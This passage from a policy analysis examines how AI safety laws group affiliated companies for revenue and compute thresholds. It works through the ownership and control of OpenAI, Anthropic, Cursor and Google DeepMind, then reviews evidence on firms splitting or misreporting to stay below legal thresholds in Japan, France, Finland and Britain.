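Under the bank test, holding 25 percent of a class of voting shares would automatically count as control. Just below 25 percent, business between the two companies would be limited to 2 percent. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could stay within that limit only if OpenAI's yearly expenses were more than about $1.2 trillion. Microsoft would therefore be in the group, or presumed to be in it, if its shares carry votes in proportion to their value. Its annual report gives its economic interest but not its share of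 the votes. If Microsoft held less than 25 percent of the votes, it could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the foundation's power over the board.

A public share prospectus would probably settle the question of votes, but OpenAI submitted its draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The full agreement between the companies is not public either, so outsiders can't rule out a veto that would count as decisive influence.

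Britain's competition authority, which can demand such documents, began examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023. It took until March 2025 to conclude that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained control in practice. A developer could train and release several models in that time. The relationship then changed again. According to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a revision in April 2026 let it work with Amazon's cloud as well.

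### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic's ownership is better documented because it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, but it has deliberately separated votes, board seats and money. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Neither the founders' company nor the trust has any economic rights through its special shares.

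The founders' company therefore has control under a majority-of-votes test, while the trust has control under a test based on directors. Both have control under the bank test, and probably neither does under the accounting test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which supports treating the founders as the final authority. However, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special voting share disappears.

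This dispute matters less for a revenue threshold than it might seem, because neither body appears to have a large business whose revenue the law could add to Anthropic's, whereas Amazon and Google do. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives Amazon 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $121.3 billion with Google over a little more than seven, whether or not it uses the computing. Sales of Claude, Anthropic's model, through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

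Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all non-voting, and generally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Both investors therefore belong in the first row of the bank table, where there is no limit on business dealings. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, investors with under 5 percent of the votes can hold non-voting interests as high as 33 percent. Amazon would stay below that even if it converted all its convertible notes (loans it can exchange for shares), which would give it 23.6 percent. For now, a 12 percent ownership cap limits the conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive it. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives Google's cap as 14.99 percent.

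If Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic carried votes, it would fall in the third row, where the business limit is 5 percent. The computing commitment averages $11 billion a year, which would be under that limit only if Anthropic's expenses exceeded $220 billion a year, so the presumption of control would almost certainly apply. Anthropic would depend on Amazon's chips equally with or without those votes, so a cloud company can avoid the presumption by giving up votes it may not need.

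The EU test would consider the contracts, but outsiders can read only parts of them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the chip prices, the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding, and the amounts of computing capacity that release Amazon's money. Broadcom, a chip company, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment. New notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. A lender with terms like these may have considerable bargaining power without owning any voting shares. A regulator would need the missing terms to judge whether that power extends to decisions about training or release.

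### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor on August 14, 2026, and the two have since counted as one developer under every test. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes the deal as part of Elon Musk's attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's AI venture is now called SpaceXAI. Cursor remains a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Open's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet*. SpaceX's revenue would therefore count if Cursor trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

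The answer was less clear four months earlier. In April, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor outright, and the two became partners in training models, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX announced on June 16 that it would use the option. It did not acquire Cursor until August, so before then a majority-of-votes test would have treated the two as separate developers, and a consolidation test probably would have too.

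American bank rules generally treat an option to buy voting shares as if the investor already owned the shares, which suggests the investor had control from April. Under the European Commission's guidance, an option usually doesn't count unless a binding agreement requires the investor to exercise it in the near future, though it can count alongside other ties. The training partnership was one such tie, but the companies didn't make clear in their announcements who decided what to train.

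The bank rule gives the better result here. If SpaceX can buy Cursor whenever it likes, Cursor's managers have good reason to follow SpaceX's wishes before the purchase. But many options expire unused, and counting every option would add the revenue of companies that never become owners.

The group may also extend beyond SpaceX. An affiliate can be a person as well as a company, so if Musk controls SpaceX, the group's revenue might include that of other businesses he controls. Whether it does depends on his votes and powers in each business.

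### Google DeepMind

Alphabet, Google's parent company, wholly owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Alphabet holds all the votes, chooses the managers and includes the laboratory in its accounts, so any test of control would treat the two as one developer.

Some facts are still hard to find from outside. American companies may leave minor subsidiaries off the lists they publish with their accounts, and an employee of "Google DeepMind" may legally work for any of several group companies. These details affect which company has to write the safety framework, but a regulator can ask for them. The developer counts as large either way, because the group's revenue is far above $500 million.

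Alphabet owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic. A control test based on votes would not group Anthropic with DeepMind, but one that took a broad enough view of Anthropic's contracts with Google might.

### When a minority stake comes with a contract

Investors often own 13 percent of a company without running it, and customers often sign long contracts with suppliers they don't control. But an investor that also has a long contract with the company can have much more power over it than the stake or the contract would give it alone, depending on what the contract covers.

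A **long computing contract** lets the supplier slow a developer down. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in. But the contract also binds the supplier, and the threat is weaker if the developer can buy elsewhere, as Anthropic does. In an announcement published by its investor GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed computing from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with it. Even a ten-year contract for chips doesn't let the supplier choose what the developer trains on them.

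Exclusive access to a model affects who can use it and on what terms. If a cloud company is the only seller, it may also be the only one that can check customers' identities or cut off a dangerous user. The developer still decides what to build and whether to release it, so placing a duty on the seller would fit this arrangement better than finding that the seller controls the developer.

A veto comes closest to control, but how close depends on what the investor can block. A veto over the sale of the company gives an investor no say over safety. An investor that can block the yearly budget might refuse to pay for evaluations, and one that can block a release shares in the decision that safety law is about. None of these vetoes lets the investor order a release. It would be sensible for an AI law to count vetoes over training, release and security, and to ignore those that only protect the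 value of the shares.

Counting every combination of a stake and a contract as control would catch more evasion, but it would also group together companies that have little to do with each other. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. When Anthropic went public, Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Google, Nvidia and others. The size of Microsoft's holding in Anthropic isn't public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that the filing doesn't generally name investors with less than 5 percent. If a regulator decided that Microsoft controlled both developers, they would be under common control and therefore affiliates of each other, even though neither can give the other orders, use its models at will or inspect its security.

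Counting the two developers as one group would not change whether they meet the American revenue thresholds, because each is far above $500 million on its own. It might change their duties and charges. A joint safety framework would require the two rivals to tell each other about their security weaknesses and training plans, which competition law might forbid. If New York charged each group an equal share, the two would owe one share instead of two, and the other developers would pay the difference.

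A second problem is that control groups could overlap. Suppose a regulator finds that two investors both control a developer. The developer has revenue of $10 billion, and the investors have revenue of $30 billion and $40 billion. Each investor is the developer's affiliate, but the investors aren't affiliates of each other, since neither controls the other and nobody controls both. Including the developer, the first investor's group has revenue of $40 billion and the second's has $50 billion. The total is $90 billion, although the three companies earned only $80 billion. A levy on group revenue would apply to the developer's revenue twice.

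The largest effect would be on small laboratories. Suppose that a cloud company buys 12 percent of a laboratory with revenue of $20 million and rents it the chips for a model above 10^26 operations. If this counts as control, the laboratory enters the upper tier because the cloud company's revenue is added to its own. If the cloud company has ten such investments, all ten laboratories enter the upper tier and become one another's affiliates. This might deter investors. Troutman (2020), a law firm, thought the bank rule could similarly discourage banks from investing in financial technology firms.

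A legislature could avoid most of this by treating such an investor like the main funder of a laboratory run by independent trustees. The investor's revenue would count in setting the laboratory's duties, but the investor's other laboratories would not be grouped with it unless the same people actually directed their work. Two rivals with the same investor would then remain separate. However, some laboratories would face heavier duties because of money they can't freely spend on safety.

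### What New York will learn about ownership

From January 2027, the disclosure statement will give New York part of the information it needs. OpenAI is privately held, so its list of owners with 5 percent or more should include Microsoft and the foundation, unless later share sales have greatly reduced the foundation's stake. If Anthropic were private, it would have to name Amazon and Google. In June 2026, Amazon still didn't disclose the size of its stake in Anthropic, and the public knew about Google's stake of roughly 14 percent from court documents, according to Fortune (2026).

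Because Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, its reporting threshold rises to 50 percent, and it won't have to list Amazon or Google. It may not have to list anyone. The founders' company holds a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes but no economic rights, and the disclosure section doesn't specify whether an "interest" means votes, money or either. The state can look up the larger holdings in Anthropic's federal filings, which is presumably why the legislature asked public companies for less, but those filings don't cover every question about control.

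The list also shows the size of each owner's stake but not how much control the owner has. According to Rijo, two charities that hold Anthropic shares have given the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote them. Depending on how the state interprets beneficial ownership, a list of owners could name a charity and leave out the person who votes its shares. The minimum contents also don't include computing contracts, exclusive access, vetoes, convertible notes or options. Before SpaceX bought Cursor, a statement from Cursor with only the minimum contents might not have disclosed SpaceX's option to take it over.

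Apart from transfers of the frontier model, developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever the information in the last one changes materially. A developer that signs a ten-year computing contract therefore needn't file again unless the state had already asked about contracts.

The New York State Senate lets the AI office decide what else the statement must contain, so the office could request any agreement that lets an outsider block training or release, buy the developer, or supply more than a set share of its computing. The office has to publish only the list of filers, not their answers, so developers would have less reason to black out the important terms. Enforcement is weaker, because a developer with a $100 billion contract to hide could easily afford the penalty for failing to file or to correct false information. That penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year,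 in addition to any unpaid assessment and other penalties under the Act.

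## Whether companies split to stay below a legal line, and what has stopped them

Nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to the new thresholds, but economists have studied other firms near legal thresholds and often find unusually many just below them. A firm can end up there by growing more slowly, misreporting its size, or splitting into several companies. Counting affiliates together prevents only splitting, so it matters which of these a study has found.

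### Japanese companies and the 1989 tax

Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, looked directly for companies splitting to stay below a tax threshold. In April 1989, Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax from which firms deduct the tax paid on their own purchases. A company with yearly sales below 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million, could calculate its deduction as if its purchases were 80 percent of its sales. If they were really 65 percent, the company saved up to about $15,000 a year. A company with sales of 1 billion yen didn't qualify, but two companies with half the sales each could together save about $30,000 a year.

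In a 2006 draft of the article, Onji compared about 14,800 companies a year, all in groups headed by listed companies, before and after the tax. By 1990, the concentration of companies at the 500 million yen threshold had risen by 12.4 percent. The concentration had fallen in the range from 570 to 990 million yen, where a single split can bring a whole business below the threshold. Changes in the companies' industry, region, age and workforce explained almost none of the rise. The same tests showed no such shift in data from 1998 and 2000, when there was no longer a threshold at 500 million yen.

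Slower growth could also have caused this pattern, so Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. After the tax arrived, new subsidiaries were more likely to be small. Onji attributes 10.7 percent of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991 to the tax, or 12.7 percent by a second method. Much of the response came within eighteen months of the tax taking effect.

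One trucking group, S-Line, founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new company shared an address, a telephone number and a legal representative with an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, so as a single company they would have been just over the threshold.

Savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to make groups with smaller parents split. Onji found no significant response among larger parents. The splits cost the government about $152 million in 1990, or 3.4 percent of the revenue it lost through its special treatment of small businesses. Nearly all the rest went to companies that would have qualified without splitting.

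Onji had to infer the splits because the data show when parents founded subsidiaries, but not whether they carved them out of existing companies. Japan was also in an investment boom, so Onji compared the number of small new subsidiaries with the number of large ones, assuming a boom would increase both. The study is still good evidence that some groups form separate companies to stay below a threshold, even for modest savings.

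### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on extra duties on worker consultation, profit sharing and accounting when they reach 50 employees, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Official data show a peak in the number of firms with exactly 49 employees.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of the duties that apply from 50 employees. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and some firms that would otherwise have grown stay below 50 employees. They estimated that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Taking into account that French wages don't fall easily, they estimated a total loss of 3.4 percent of national output.

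However, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak appears only in tax records, where employers state their own size, and disappears when researchers count workers from individual social security records. Many employers had evidently understated their workforce, which carried no substantial penalty and could help them avoid the labour rules. The rules may therefore cost the economy less than studies that assume full compliance have found.

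Neither result shows that French firms split, but misreporting is also a risk for compute thresholds, because developers calculate their own totals. A developer whose model took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.98 × 10^25 and stay within the European Commission's 30 percent margin of error. This would be much easier than creating a second company, and counting affiliates together would not prevent it. To detect this, a regulator would need a second set of records, as in France, such as a cloud firm's records.

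### Paperwork as a reason to stay small

Finland exempts firms with low turnover from charging VAT and reporting their sales. While the threshold was still €10,000 or lower, many firms clustered just below it, according to *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary by the research institute VATT. Neither large changes in the tax itself nor a relief scheme introduced in 2004 affected the clustering. VATT attributes the clustering to the burden of reporting and of understanding the rules.

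This matters for AI because the new state laws mostly require work, not payments. But these Finnish firms were tiny, and learning the VAT rules could have cost them a noticeable part of their income. The result is therefore more relevant to a developer that can barely afford a safety framework than to one with billions in revenue.

Some firms choose to be covered by a rule they could avoid. Using British tax records from 2004 to 2014, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found that firms clustered below the VAT threshold, yet almost half the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Voluntary registration was more common among firms that bought more of their inputs or sold less to consumers. A registered firm can recover the tax on its purchases, and its business customers can usually recover the tax it charges them. Similarly, if an AI developer's business customers wanted a safety framework, it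 might write one even when the law didn't require it. Splitting to avoid the requirement would then save it less, though it could still abandon a voluntary framework later.

### Automatic aggregation

For decades, American corporations paid a lower tax rate on the first part of their income, so a group could save tax by forming many corporations. Officials could refuse the benefit if tax avoidance was a major purpose of forming them. In 1969, Congress limited each controlled group to one set of these benefits, whatever its reasons for having several companies, and phased in the limit over several years.

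The tax authority now mainly has to prove ownership. A parent and a subsidiary are in the same controlled group if the parent holds at least 80 percent of the subsidiary's votes or value. Congress abolished the lower rate in 2017, but other laws still use similar group definitions. One is the rule that employers with 50 or more full-time workers must offer health insurance or risk a penalty.

A fixed ownership percentage is easy to apply, but some companies fall just short of it. In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer* (1982), one man held 77.49 percent of one company and at least 87.5 percent of another. The Supreme Court decided that the companies weren't a controlled group, because the people who owned shares in both had to hold at least 80 percent of each. In 2004, Congress dropped the 80 percent requirement from the rules for dividing tax benefits within this kind of group.

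Japan had an aggregation rule too, but the authorities could combine a parent and its subsidiary only if the parent had founded the subsidiary with assets instead of cash and related parties closely held the shares. Even then, they taxed the subsidiary separately in later years if it was in a different industry from its parent. Onji thought that firms could easily avoid the rule. The Japanese splits are therefore evidence against aggregation rules with loopholes, but they don't show how well broader definitions, like those in the American AI laws, work. The American reform doesn't show this either, because Congress's decision to change the law isn't evidence of how much splitting the change prevented.

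Britain gives its tax authority more discretion. When the VAT threshold was £85,000, a business that split in two could sell £170,000 without charging the tax, as Warren explains in *Better together?*. The authority can order that the two businesses count as one, but it must first prove that they have financial, economic and organizational links, according to Warrington Worldwide, a local news site. It doesn't have to prove a motive. However, the order can't take effect before the day the authority makes it. If an AI law worked this way, a developer could release a model without a safety framework before the regulator finished investigating.

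### A ban on dividing to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They have to add up transactions on the same day if they know the transactions were made by or for the same person, and it is a crime to divide a transaction to avoid the report. Seferis and Fist took the term "compute structuring" from this offence.

To convict someone of dividing cash to avoid a reporting rule, prosecutors must prove that the person knew about the rule and divided the money to avoid it. Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a Nevada casino $100,000 in cash but learned that the casino would have to report it. He then went from bank to bank, buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that dividing the money was illegal. Congress removed this additional requirement the same year.

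The ban can also punish people who earned their money legally. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money was legally earned in about nine in ten of the seizure cases it could assess. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

A similar ban could cover splits that an ownership test would miss, such as two unrelated laboratories agreeing to divide a training run so that each half stays below 10^26 operations. But companies also divide for other reasons, including tax, investment and access to electricity, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company meant to avoid the threshold without written evidence such as an email. A ban would therefore work best alongside automatic aggregation, as it does in banking.

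### Assessing divided projects together

European environmental law focuses on the project, requiring developers to have the effects of certain large projects assessed before they build. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had set thresholds for projects such as forestry and peat extraction based only on size, without preventing developers from avoiding them by dividing the work. No peat project had undergone an assessment, although peat extraction had become industrial.

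The court applied the same principle in 2008 to Madrid, which had divided the renovation of its ring road into more than a dozen projects. It said the city couldn't avoid an assessment by splitting the work if the projects together were likely to have significant effects, but the new tunnels were already open by then.

In 2009, the court considered a power line between Italy and Austria. Only 7.4 kilometres of it were in Austria, below the 15-kilometre threshold for an assessment. The court counted the whole line, including the part in Italy, where Austria had no authority.

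Under this approach, the authority has to show that the parts belong together and are likely to have significant effects in combination. It doesn't have to prove common ownership or an intention to avoid the law. The same reasoning would cover a model that several firms had trained in turn, even if no single company had performed 10^26 operations. But the authority would have to decide which firms' work belonged together, and the last firm might be held responsible for effects that mostly came from earlier training.

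| Response | What the authority must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic aggregation | Ownership or control | Misses cooperation between independent firms |
| British VAT order | Financial, economic and organizational links | Doesn't apply to the past |
| Ban on avoidance | Knowledge of the rule and an intention to avoid it | Motive is hard to prove |
| Cumulative assessment | That the parts belong together and have significant combined effects | Disputes over what belongs together, sometimes after the work is done |

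### Would AI developers behave the same way?

AI developers are much larger than the Japanese companies that split, but the incentive to split probably depends on the saving relative to the size of the business. A typical Japanese company at the threshold saved about 0.45 percent of its sales. If the upper tier's duties cost Alder $3 million a year, avoiding them would save it a similar share, about 0.38 percent of its revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same $3 million would be 0.006 percent. Like Japan's larger parents, the leading developers would have little reason to split for this saving alone.

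Few firms are in Alder's position, partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer that split openly to avoid safety duties might also lose customers and staff, which would probably deter some firms. But publicity alone doesn't prevent splitting. The Japanese groups split even though their parent companies were publicly listed and a published directory included their subsidiaries.

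Dividing a training run would be expensive for independent firms, which would have to trust each other with a valuable model. Two sister companies could keep using the same chips and engineers and would only need to sign a contract halfway through, without reducing the total compute. Japanese groups, however, commonly separated their transport operations, which depended less on the rest of the business. An AI developer would likewise find it easier to separate its sales staff than half a training run, and the state laws already count both companies' revenue.

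Fines can also be much larger than the cost of paperwork. The European Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. This gives a developer that doubts it can meet the safety duties a strong reason to look for a way out of them, though one that expects to comply has less reason to fear the fine.

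### The 2025 forecasts and the 2026 counts

More developers will be near the thresholds if the number of large models grows as researchers expect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much computing the industry would have and how much of it would go to training, then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. When the method was applied to 2020 through 2023, its ranges included all the actual counts.

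| | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Forecast, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Recorded by CSIS, May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Forecast, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

*(Forecasts are medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.)*

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar central forecast of around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its slower scenario and about 80 in its faster one.

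The recorded figures are far below both forecasts, but they are too incomplete to show that the forecasts were wrong. The number of models ever released above 10^25 can't fall from 30 to 18, so the two counts must have used different lists or estimates. An Epoch AI list that stops in mid-2025 already includes 33 models above 10^25 and 22 more that might be. Epoch considered only nine of the 33 estimates highly precise. When developers don't publish enough information, Epoch often estimates training compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Onji's study of Japan for AI, because they can't tell whether a developer stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 or went on to 1.5 × 10^26.

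The 33 models came from only twelve developers, so the number of models may grow much faster than the number of companies that could split. But as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach a fixed threshold, and they have more to gain from avoiding its duties. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of that run's compute, with little growth in that number through 2028. Such a threshold would exempt smaller developers, but those just above it could still avoid it by splitting a run in two.

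### No documented case so far

As of the end of November 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI developer restructuring to avoid a threshold or levy. The best-known recent corporate changes are not examples, since OpenAI stayed far above every revenue threshold after its 2025 reorganization and SpaceX made its group larger by buying Cursor.

The absence of known splits is weak evidence that developers won't split. If each of twelve developers had a 10 percent chance of splitting by now, there would still be a 28 percent chance that none had. If outsiders noticed only half of such splits, there would be a 54 percent chance that they had noticed none.

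Developers have also had little time to split and little to gain from it. California's law has applied for eleven months, and New York hasn't yet charged anyone. Japanese companies responded quickly, some before the tax began, but they could save money by forming a subsidiary. An AI developer can't escape the American revenue threshold that way. The absence of cases might therefore mean that aggregation is working, or that no developer has wanted to split.

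The laws are weaker where a training run passes between companies, or where an investor has influence without formal control. A split of either kind might look like an ordinary business contract, and its terms could be confidential. A company that has stayed below the threshold from the start won't have to file New York's disclosure statements, so those statements won't reveal its split.
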